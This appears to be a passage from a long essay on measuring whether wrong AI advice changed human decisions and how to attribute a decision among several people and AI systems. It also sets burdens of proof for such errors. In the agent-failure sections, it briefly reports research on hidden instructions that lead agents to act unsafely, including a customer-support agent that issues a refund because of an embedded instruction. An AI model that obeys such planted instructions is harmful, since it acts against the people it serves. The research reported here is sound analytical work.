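Few files contain a log that settles the matter so clearly. Usually the reviewer knows only that the caseworker had the false report when she denied the claim. Knowing how often false advice changes decisions in general would help the reviewer. Researchers have measured this with judges, doctors, hotline workers and, most usefully for our example, caseworkers who answer questions about food benefits.

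### Three ways to measure a change of mind

One way to measure how often wrong AI advice changes decisions is to show the advice in some randomly chosen cases and withhold it in the rest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At bail hearings, a judge either released the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demanded cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scored each person's risk from age and criminal history, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in about half the cases.

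| The tool recommended | Judge demanded cash without seeing the recommendation | Judge demanded cash after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% of 344 cases | 52% of 335 cases |
| Signature bond | 15% of 599 cases | 11% of 613 cases |
| Either | 25% of 943 cases | 26% of 948 cases |

The tool seems to have made the judge harsher towards some people and more lenient towards others. These nearly cancelled out, so the bottom row shows almost no overall effect. Each of the two effects is only about twice its standard error, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

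A trial like this measures average effects, so it cannot identify the people who had to find cash because of the tool. The bounds on the probability of necessity do imply that they were at least 16 per cent of those from whom the judge demanded cash after seeing that recommendation. The researchers also could not tell which recommendations were wrong, because when a judge demands cash from someone, nobody learns how that person would have behaved on a signature bond.

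Another way is to record a person's judgment before she sees the advice and again afterwards, a design that *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the judge-advisor system. If the judgment is a number, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial)/(advice − initial).

Suppose a caseworker estimates a claimant's weekly income at 40 dollars, a tool says 80, and she settles on 60. The weight is (60 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.5, meaning she moved half the distance to the tool's figure. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If she had started at 79 and ended at 82, the weight would be 3. If she had started at 80, the weight would be undefined, although the tool's agreement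 might have stopped her from checking further, which a court applying *Chapman* would care about.

People also change their minds without any advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer 736 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that cites medical sources. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and turned 23 right ones into wrong ones. By the paper's counts, CORA's answer was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases and apparently right in the other six, where the doctors must have abandoned a correct answer for a reason other than wrong advice. The study had no group that reconsidered without CORA, so we cannot tell how many of the 17 answers would have changed anyway.

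The third method is to plant advice that the researchers know is wrong and count how many people adopt it. This is the closest to our reviewer's problem. Because the researchers write the errors themselves, the results don't go out of date as soon as models improve, though a better model's rarer mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones. The method overstates the influence of advice if the researchers don't check how many people would have made the same mistake unaided.

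### Wrong advice against no advice

The rate at which people follow wrong AI advice can greatly overstate how often that advice changes their answers. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot that was secretly set to be right or wrong. Participants who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. But 54 per cent of people answered wrongly with no chatbot available, against 69 per cent when the chatbot was wrong. So as few as 22 per cent of the wrong answers given when the chatbot was wrong may have depended on it.

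The same experiment separates the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of good advice. Accuracy was 46 per cent without the chatbot, 71 per cent with a correct one and 31 per cent with a faulty one. Of the 40-point gap between the correct and faulty chatbots, only 15 points are harm from wrong advice, and the other 25 are the benefit of correct advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which for half the doctors contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and the others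 84.9, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The training therefore did not fully protect the doctors from the errors. But the comparison group had error-free advice instead of none, so the trial does not show how much worse the doctors given flawed advice did than they would have done alone.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) did include a group with no advice. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food benefits, and gave each one 45 multiple-choice questions about the rules. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. Overall, the suggestions raised average accuracy from 49 to 70 per cent.

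The table covers the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. The last column gives the probability of necessity, which is the share of wrong answers after a wrong suggestion that the caseworker would have got right without the suggestion. The calculation treats the measured rates as exact.

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers that depended on the wrong suggestion |
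|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 64% to 100% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 41% to 69% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 11% to 26% |

Caseworkers were most often wrong on hard questions, but the chatbot seldom caused those errors, because most caseworkers would have been wrong without it. On easy questions, the chatbot caused most of the wrong answers. The rates for easy questions are rough, since only four of the 35 questions were easy, and Gosciak and colleagues judged difficulty by how well the unaided group had done.

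Advice can also lead people to decide when they would otherwise have waited. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that their chatbot nearly always got wrong, and people could always decline to answer. In one experiment people declined 44 per cent of the questions without the chatbot and 3 per cent with it. When the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as our caseworker's report did, the rate fell from 35 to 1 per cent. Without the false report, the caseworker might therefore have put off her decision and written to the claimant to ask about the missed appointment.

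### Small effects on average

These results seem at first to conflict with what happens in real institutions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that AI tools have so far had little or no effect on judges' pretrial and sentencing rulings. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists, a classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot from the notes of those who had not. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026) reports another null result, from an experiment on donations.

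Part of the explanation is that real advice is mostly right, or at least mostly agrees with what the person would have done. If a tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and half of those errors change the decision, it wrongly changes 2.5 per cent of all decisions. The Dane County trial, with nearly 1,900 cases, measured changes in agreement with a standard error of 2 percentage points, so an effect that small would be hard to distinguish from chance. An office could truthfully report that its tool had no measurable effect on denials even if half of the tool's errors had changed the decision.

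Trials of advice in general are therefore of little use to our reviewer, who already knows that the advice in her case was wrong and needs the rate at which wrong advice changes decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several such trials with doctors, in which access to a language model sometimes improved diagnosis and sometimes made no significant difference.

### What predicts an override

The best evidence from real work comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 and marked the most worrying cases as mandatory investigations, which they could drop only with a supervisor's approval. Some scores were wrong because the software had been reading certain records as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*,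 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases marked mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake. They also investigated high-risk cases about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. So they noticed some errors without being told of them. But nobody knows how many of the wrongly marked families they investigated only because of the mark.

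De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the workers remained independent of the tool, but could not test either. The workers could still hear the call and look up the original records, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. The benefits caseworker may have neither advantage. If the income report came from an employer database she cannot open, she has no way to catch the error.

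*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience helped radiologists resist wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system, and the first ten suggestions were all correct. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Among Gosciak's caseworkers, however, years of experience were only weakly related to accuracy. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's quality had almost no relation to its actual quality (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with a poor chatbot about as often as with a good one.

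When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for a right answer and took ten cents for a wrong one, they asked for the advice less often and their accuracy with the chatbot rose from 10 to 17 per cent in one experiment. With the same payments but no chatbot, accuracy was 33 per cent.

Explanations and sources don't reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review for medical educators, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the CORA study, doctors who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported CORA, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and some doctors may have judged the citation supportive because the answer had already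 convinced them. Still, a reviewer should take note if the false income report named an employer and a pay date.

Overrides, which an office may cite as proof that its staff think for themselves, show that staff sometimes disagree with an AI tool but not that they catch its mistakes. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and a participant who overrode it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one. Different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it but didn't make them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

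### Looking for influence in chat logs

All of these studies involve people whom researchers were watching or whose decisions an agency had recorded. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for influence in ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. One model screened out conversations such as routine coding help, and another rated the rest for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Where it rated the potential at least moderate, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened.

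In that last step, a false belief counted only if the user had explicitly said, for example, that she was now convinced or had acted on it. A distorted action counted only if the user had acted because of the AI and had also expressed regret or recognised that the action did not reflect her own judgment. The model had to answer "Unknown" if the transcript was ambiguous. By these rules, 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720) contained a distorted belief and 0.018 per cent (roughly 270) contained a distorted action. The researchers found no distorted value judgments.

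There are good reasons for such a rule. A user who writes "that makes sense" may only be polite, one who plans to quit her job may never do it, and one who regrets quitting may have decided before she opened the chat. The events are also rare, so a looser rule that wrongly included just one conversation in a thousand would have added 1,500 false cases to the 720.

The rule leaves out everyone who closed the chat, acted on the advice and never returned to mention it. The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not match a complaint in a later chat to the advice. The rule also leaves out users who sent a message that Claude had written and were content with it. That is sensible in a study of whether people act against their own values, but these users' actions depended on the AI as much as those of users who had regrets. Most users who had adopted a false belief went on believing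 it, which suggests that regret is a poor way to detect influence. Sharma and colleagues call their figures a likely lower bound.

The 0.018 per cent figure is a share of all conversations, about 40 per cent of which concerned software, so it is not the chance that bad advice will change what someone does. If a benefits office used the same rule, and counted a false report as influential only when a caseworker said so and regretted it, it would find hardly any influential reports.

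### A starting probability for one claim

Our reviewer can use a rate from a trial as a starting probability, then adjust it for what the file shows. Suppose the benefit rules forgive a first missed appointment, so the claim should have succeeded, and most caseworkers know it. She might then borrow the rates for easy questions in Gosciak's experiment. At those rates, 250 of 1,000 caseworkers with this file would wrongly deny the claim without the false report, and 703 would deny it with the report. If the report never leads anyone to grant a claim, 453 of the 703 denials, or 64 per cent, depended on it.

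She then reads the denial letter, which mentions only the missed appointment. Suppose one in five of the 453 caseworkers who needed the report would have written such a letter, since most people who relied on the income would mention it, and four in five of the 250 who did not need the report would have. That leaves about 91 who needed it and 200 who did not, so the probability that the report was needed falls to 31 per cent.

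Finally, the software finds an unsent letter granting the claim, which the caseworker began before she opened the report. Suppose 30 per cent of caseworkers whose decisions the report changed would have left such a draft, compared with 2 per cent of those who would have denied the claim anyway. About 27 caseworkers remain in the first group and 4 in the second, so the probability that the report changed her decision rises to 87 per cent.

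| What the reviewer knows | Starting from easy questions | Starting from hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong report and a denial | 64% | 11% |
| The letter mentions only the appointment | 31% | 3% |
| There is also an earlier draft granting the claim | 87% | 31% |

The right-hand column shows the result from the same evidence if the appointment rule is obscure and 776 of the 1,000 caseworkers would have got it wrong unaided. The starting rate she chooses determines whether the finding is "probably harmful" or "probably harmless", and no trial can settle which rate she should use. Two reviewers may disagree about the claim because they disagree about how well the staff know the rules.

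The office can check that in its own files, which should show how often staff deny claims that have one missed appointment and no income problem. That rate is a better guide than the answers from Los Angeles, because Gosciak's participants advised applicants instead of deciding claims, their clients were hypothetical, and 37 per cent of the participants failed an attention test. The caseworker's own history is better still. If she excuses a single missed appointment nine times in ten, only 100 in 1,000 caseworkers like her would have denied this claim without the report. The starting probability then becomes 86 per cent, provided she responds to false reports much as the others do.

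The rates apply only to people who saw the advice. If no log shows whether the caseworker opened the report, the reviewer has to allow for the chance that she never did. About 70 per cent of the doctors in the Pakistani trial consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If caseworkers open reports equally often, and are no more likely to open them on doubtful claims, the starting figure from easy questions drops from 64 to 56 per cent.

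The adjustments have their own weakness, because the reviewer has to estimate how often each kind of caseworker would leave each kind of trace. She must also avoid counting one fact twice. If the caseworker copied her letter from her notes and both give the appointment as the reason, the two documents together are little more evidence than one alone.

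## Attributing a decision to one component among several

So far, a single caseworker has decided the claim, and the reviewer has had to judge the effect of one false report. Many offices divide a decision among several people and systems, and more than one may make a mistake. A reviewer could then know exactly what everyone would have done without the mistakes and still conclude that no mistake mattered.

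### Three votes to deny

Suppose an AI tool and two officers, Reed and Costa, vote on each claim at the benefits office, and two votes are enough to deny it. All three wrongly vote to deny our claimant. The tool relies on the false income report, Reed misreads the appointment rule, and Costa applies last year's income limit.

If the reviewer corrects only the tool's vote, Reed and Costa still outvote it, so the tool's error is not a but-for cause of the denial. The same is true of Reed's error and Costa's. The reviewer has therefore excused every error in the file, although the office would have granted the claim if nobody had made any. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Here, any two of the votes were enough. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of lightning and an arsonist's match that reach a forest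 together. If either alone would have burned the forest down, neither is a but-for cause of the fire.

Now suppose that Reed never opened the file and copied the tool's vote. If the tool had voted to grant, Reed would have too, and the claimant would have won by two votes to one. The tool's error is now a but-for cause, even though the voting record looks the same as before. A reviewer who treats the votes as independent will excuse an error that decided the claim.

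### Contributing without being decisive

Lawyers have long known that the but-for test fails here. The best-known fix is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. The reviewer looks for a set of events that actually happened and were together enough to produce the outcome. An event in the set is a cause if the set would no longer be enough without it. The tool's vote and Costa's were enough to deny the claim, and Costa's alone was not, so the tool's vote is a cause. By the same reasoning, Reed's vote and Costa's are also causes, whether or not Reed copied.

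Wright's test suits a reviewer applying *Chapman*, who has to ask whether an error contributed to the decision. But Halpern objects that nobody has properly defined when a set of conditions is "enough" for an outcome. In one of his examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem enough for her death, which would make Claire's poison a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison would take effect. Halpern replies that the two events were already enough, since Pamela dies whether or not she is alive at that moment.

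He thinks a proper definition needs structural equations, which state how the value of each variable depends on the others. Wright is sceptical of such formal accounts, but *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that the equations can express his test.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl used structural equations to define causation differently. In our claim, each vote is a variable, with 1 for a denial and 0 for a grant, and one equation makes the decision a denial if the votes add up to at least two. Under the version they published in 2005, the reviewer may ask the but-for question while imagining changes to the other variables. If Reed had voted to grant, the tool's vote would have been decisive, so it is a cause. To keep the imagined changes from creating causes artificially, the definition also requires that the tool's vote to deny still produce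 a denial once those changes are made.

The condition does not exclude every implausible cause. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition, only the winner's supporters are causes of the victory. But if a third candidate stands and gets no votes, the two people who voted for the loser also become causes of the victory. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) therefore lets the reviewer hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had.

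Under the 2015 definition, if the three votes were independent, no single vote caused our claimant's denial, but any two together did, so each vote is part of a cause. Halpern accepts that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one in this sense. If Reed copied the tool, the tool's vote is a cause by itself, and Reed's and Costa's votes together are another. The 2015 definition therefore distinguishes the two situations, while the NESS test and the 2005 version treat all three votes as causes in both.

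### A vote that nobody opened

Holding facts fixed is most useful when events happen in sequence. Suppose the votes arrive in sealed envelopes, and a clerk opens them one by one until there are two denials. She opens the tool's and Reed's, sends the denial letter, and leaves Costa's envelope sealed. The tool's vote is still not a but-for cause, because if it had been a grant, the clerk would have opened Costa's denial. But the reviewer may hold fixed the fact that nobody opened Costa's envelope, and then a grant from the tool would leave only one denial. The tool's and Reed's votes are therefore causes, but Costa's is not.

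The standard example in philosophy has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, but most people say Suzy broke it.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, dispute this. They focus on what people chose to do, and nobody chooses when a rock arrives. They argue that if two assassins shoot the same victim without knowing about each other, we hold both responsible whichever bullet lands first. On their account, Costa is as responsible as Reed. The disagreement is partly about what the reviewer wants to know. If she is asking how this denial came about, the sealed envelope had nothing to do with it. If she is assessing the staff, Costa's mistake was as bad as Reed's, and only luck kept it out of the decision.

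Some offices add up risk points instead of counting votes, which makes causes harder to identify. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the 2015 definition makes the two companies a cause only together. If it takes 80, the larger polluter is the only cause under the 2015 definition, but under the older versions the smaller one may be a cause too, depending on whether the larger could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Similarly, suppose an AI tool gives a claimant 100 risk points, an officer adds 60, and denial takes 80. Under the older versions, whether the officer's points helped to cause the denial could depend on which scores the tool is able to give, a design decision unconnected with the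 claimant.

Halpern considers it a strength that the answer depends on the model, because people can then argue openly about which model describes the situation better. That is fair, but choosing the variables, like choosing the baseline, gives a person a good deal of control over the finding.

### Degrees and shares

All these tests sort events into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, put a number on the difference between a narrow vote and a lopsided one. An event that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a cause the degree is

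1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the event became decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win it is 1. In our claim, one other vote must change before the tool's matters, so the tool, Reed and Costa each get 1/2. If Reed copied the tool, the tool gets 1 and the officers still get 1/2.

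These numbers are not shares of a whole, and here they add up to more than 1. The Shapley value, which economists designed to divide the profits of a joint venture, does give shares. The reviewer corrects the votes one at a time in a random order and credits the vote whose correction overturns the denial. If the votes are independent, that is always the second vote corrected. Each vote comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3. If Reed copied the tool, correcting the tool's vote also changes his. The tool then gets the credit whenever its vote is corrected first or second, which happens in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Reed and Costa get 1/6 each.

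| Test | Three independent votes | Reed copied the tool |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | No cause | The tool |
| NESS | All three are causes | All three are causes |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | All three are causes | All three are causes |
| Halpern, 2015 | Any two together | The tool alone; Reed and Costa together |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | Tool 1, Reed 1/2, Costa 1/2 |
| Shapley share | 1/3 each | Tool 2/3, Reed 1/6, Costa 1/6 |

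The degree of responsibility measures how close a vote came to being decisive, while the Shapley share measures how much of the outcome is attributed to it. A supporter's degree of responsibility rises from 1/6 in the 11–0 win to 1 in the 6–5 win, but her Shapley share rises only from 1/11 to 1/6, because the outcome is still divided among six supporters.

Neither number is a probability. A share of 1/3 does not mean the claimant had a one-in-three chance of winning without the tool's error. If the votes were independent, she would have lost even without it. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), the particular number may not mean much, but the numbers can still be used to rank events by how much they mattered. Halpern calls his own formula naive and suggests alternatives, such as halving the degree with every extra change or giving some voters more weight.

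A reviewer who is unsure whether Reed copied can average the tool's degree of responsibility over the two possibilities. If she puts the chance of copying at 40 per cent, the expected degree is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Chockler and Halpern define blame by the same kind of average, but they use the probabilities that the person being judged held, or ought to have held, before acting.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that blame should not rest on causal effects alone, partly because Shapley shares and similar measures assign more blame to whoever contributes more to the task. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. When such a system makes a mistake, they ask whether people working alone would have made it too, which is a but-for test. If not, the AI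 and the designers of the referral mechanism are responsible. If so, the AI and the designers are still responsible when the AI did not refer the case, although a referral would have changed nothing. This second rule is a standard for how an AI system ought to behave when it might be wrong. It may be a good standard, but a reviewer can't use it to find out whether an error changed a decision.

### Errors that matter only together

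Appeal courts face the same problem when a trial contains several errors, none of which seems to have changed the verdict on its own. Under the American doctrine of cumulative error, judges who find each error harmless must still consider their combined effect, and may reverse because of it. In effect, they apply the but-for test to the errors as a group. By the same test, the denial is overturned, because the claimant wins if the reviewer corrects both the tool's vote and Reed's.

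The doctrine covers only errors, whereas the tests above apply to any event. Suppose that Reed and Costa had each denied the claim for a good reason and only the tool was wrong. There would then be no other errors to add to the tool's, and a reviewer who judges errors by their effect on the outcome would let the denial stand. The tool's vote would still be a cause under the NESS test. *Chapman* and *Strickland* differ on whether that matters, and no definition of cause can settle the question.

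### Which agent made the decisive mistake?

When a team of AI agents fails, its developers need to know which agent to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, Who&When, to test whether language models could identify that agent.

One definition of a decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, with everything before it unchanged. If there are several, the earliest is chosen. This is the but-for test with a tie-break, and it fails in the same way. If two agents independently make mistakes that would each make the task fail, correcting only one still leaves a failure, so neither mistake counts as decisive. The definition in *Who Broke the System?* (2026) is much the same and applies only when at least one correction would have made the task succeed on its own.

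Who&When contains 184 labelled failures from 127 agent systems. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems for particular questions. The exception is Magentic-One, a team of five agents that Zhang and colleagues chose as a realistic, carefully designed example. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and naming the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled those by discussion.

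Language models then read the same logs, and the best method named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. *AgenTracer* later ran newer models on the benchmark. The table gives results for models that could compare the log with the correct answer or solution.

| Judge | Agent, assembled systems | Step, assembled systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
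|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once | 54% | 13% | 55% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 31% | 57% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 30% | 52% | 10% |

The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the others from *AgenTracer* (2025). The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. Logs from the assembled systems have at most ten steps, so guessing works fairly well there. In the longest Magentic-One logs, of 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o almost never found the right step. It was better at finding patterns across many failures, and every method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, but this is less useful for reviewing a single failure.

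The experts' labels are also judgments from reading, because nobody corrected the step and ran the system again. Better models would not remove this deeper problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of a finished log cannot tell a cause of failure from something that occurs alongside it. They tried to learn from logs which route brings in the hidden instructions that make agents do something unsafe. Responses from online services carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but the designers of the test had put the attack there in 84.6 per cent of the tasks whose route could be labelled.

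Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor, avoids relying on readers. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with known causes. But every failure in the collection has a single decisive error, so a model could score perfectly on it and still fail on our case of three votes.

### Running the failure again

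With software, a reviewer can also run the thought experiment. She restores the system to its state just before the suspect step, corrects that step, and reruns everything after it. Later agents then respond to the corrected version, so she does not have to work out by hand which of their outputs the error affected.

Several groups did this in 2026. In *CausalFlow* (2026), researchers replaced one step of a failed run, re-executed the rest to see whether the outcome changed, and kept the successful corrections as repairs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe experiments that changed what an agent saw or inherited, with some large effects:

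- A coding agent fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when researchers reset the code before each one, but 36.5 per cent when it inherited the results of its earlier repairs.
- In a repeated game, one model cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time. When researchers replaced 78 of the 80 rounds in its history with invented cooperative ones, it cooperated 97.4 per cent of the time.
- Models were much more likely to correct a false claim when the identical words appeared to come from a user or a tool and not from their own earlier reasoning. The gain ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

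Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the replay methods they reviewed came with a measurement of how closely the replays matched the original runs. They tested their own replays at 24 points in a simulated task where tools sometimes failed at random. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed, and every copy matched the original once the researchers saved that too. The differences never changed the final score, but the test used a fixed program and no language model, so their importance for real agents is unknown.

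Language models add randomness of their own, since they usually draw each word from a range of likely ones. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that models on shared servers vary even when the user turns this sampling off, partly because the servers process many requests together. One successful replay therefore proves little. Suppose a system fails in 60 of 100 replays from a given point with no changes. A developer who corrects a step and replays once has a 40 per cent chance of success even if the correction is useless. If she runs 100 corrected replays and 20 fail, she has real evidence that the correction helps, with a standard error of four or five points on each figure. By the formula for the probability of necessity, at least two-thirds of the failures depended on the step, but she still does not know whether the original failure was one of them.

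Repeating a run from an early step redraws that step and everything after it, so an irrelevant step may seem to matter because a later, crucial decision is redrawn too. To avoid this error, Shah attributes the outcome to the latest step at which a fresh draw still clearly changes it. In his example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction, decides to give a refund, and then issues it. Redrawing the step that issues the refund changes nothing because the agent has already decided, so the cause is the decision before it.

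Shah uses repeated runs to calculate Shapley shares for failures that need two mistakes. In an artificial system where the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, those steps had shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and the other step had almost none. All the shares summed to 0.909, close to the true combined effect of 0.91, whereas the effects from testing one step at a time summed to more than the total. Shah tested the method only on artificial systems like this one, and used mock tools because an agent that issues real refunds would issue another in every replay.

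### The part that nobody can replay

The office cannot restore Reed to the moment before he voted, let alone do so a hundred times. The same difficulty arises even in an ordinary chat. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a method in which researchers change one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and then replay the user's later messages exactly as she wrote them. The model can respond to the change, but the user can't, even though she might have asked something else after a different reply.

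In the voting office, the reviewer can rerun the tool but has to estimate how Costa and Reed would have voted. Suppose she corrects the income report, runs the tool 100 times, and gets 95 votes to grant. She assumes that Costa would have voted to deny regardless. If she estimates from the office's log that there is an 80 per cent chance Reed copied the tool's vote, and he would otherwise have voted to deny, the chance that the false report decided the claim is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent. Another thousand runs would hardly change that figure, because most of the remaining doubt is about Reed.

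## Burdens of proof and automatic reversal when influence cannot be shown

In the voting office, the reviewer concluded that there was a 76 per cent chance that the false report decided the claim. More work is unlikely to settle the question, but she still has to let the denial stand or have someone decide the claim again. Whether a flawed decision stands therefore often depends on the rule for doubtful cases.

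### When deciding again is worth the cost

Let p be the chance that the error changed the decision, H the harm of leaving a changed decision in place, and R the cost of deciding again. Leaving the decision alone causes an expected harm of p × H, so the office should redo it when

p × H > R, or equivalently p > R/H.

Suppose the benefit is worth $2,000 to the claimant (H) and a fresh decision costs the office $100 in staff time (R). The threshold, R/H, is then 5 per cent.

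With a threshold that low, reviewers can disagree about p and still agree on what to do. In the earlier example, two reviewers disagreed about how well the staff knew the appointment rule, and put the chance that the report changed the denial at 64 and 11 per cent. Both should reopen the claim if the threshold is 5 per cent, but only the first should if it is 50. Reviewers can also sometimes reach a decision when they know only the limits on the probability of necessity. The range for *Fulminante*, 30 to 100 per cent, doesn't show whether the confession probably mattered, but all of it is far above 5 per cent.

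Estimating p also takes work. A benefits office could easily spend longer collecting logs, interviewing the caseworker and rerunning the tool than deciding the claim again on a corrected file. In a murder case, reading a transcript takes much less work than holding a new trial. Many offices therefore lack one of the reasons courts have to investigate influence.

The certainty that courts require implies a ratio between H and R, though courts do not describe their tests as thresholds. Barry Edwards reads *Strickland* as setting a threshold above zero and below 50 per cent. The other figures below are rough readings of the legal phrases, and no court has set them.

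| Rule | The decision falls if p is above | Implied harm of leaving it, as a multiple of the cost of redoing it |
|---|---|---|
| *Chapman*: any reasonable doubt | About 10% | 10 |
| *Strickland*: a reasonable probability | Something between 0 and 50% | More than 2 |
| *Brecht*: grave doubt | About 50% | 2 |
| Wisconsin's rule in *Loomis*: clear and convincing evidence | About 75% | 1.3 |

The comparison is loose, because only *Strickland* is strictly about a changed outcome and the others concern influence, but it still helps in checking the reasons judges give. Rehnquist defended the *Brecht* rule mainly by pointing to the harm done by late retrials. That ground alone would justify moving the threshold from 10 to 50 per cent only if a late retrial did five times as much harm as an early one, which is a lot to assume. Loomis asked only for a new sentencing hearing, which takes far less time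 than a trial, yet he faced the highest threshold in the table.

The formula assumes that the second decision will undo the harm. If a retrial does so only half the time, the threshold doubles. Someone also has to decide how large H is when the defendant is guilty or the claimant was never entitled to the benefit. Judges who uphold a conviction because the evidence of guilt is overwhelming may be treating H as close to zero, although they present their ruling as a finding about p.

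### Errors made on purpose

In *Harmless Error* (2001), the economist William Landes and the federal appeal judge Richard Posner developed an economic model of when an error should lead to reversal and tested it on more than 1,000 defendants who appealed to federal courts between 1996 and 1998. They found that an error is less likely to be harmful when the defendant would probably have been convicted without it, as Edwards's jury model also implies.

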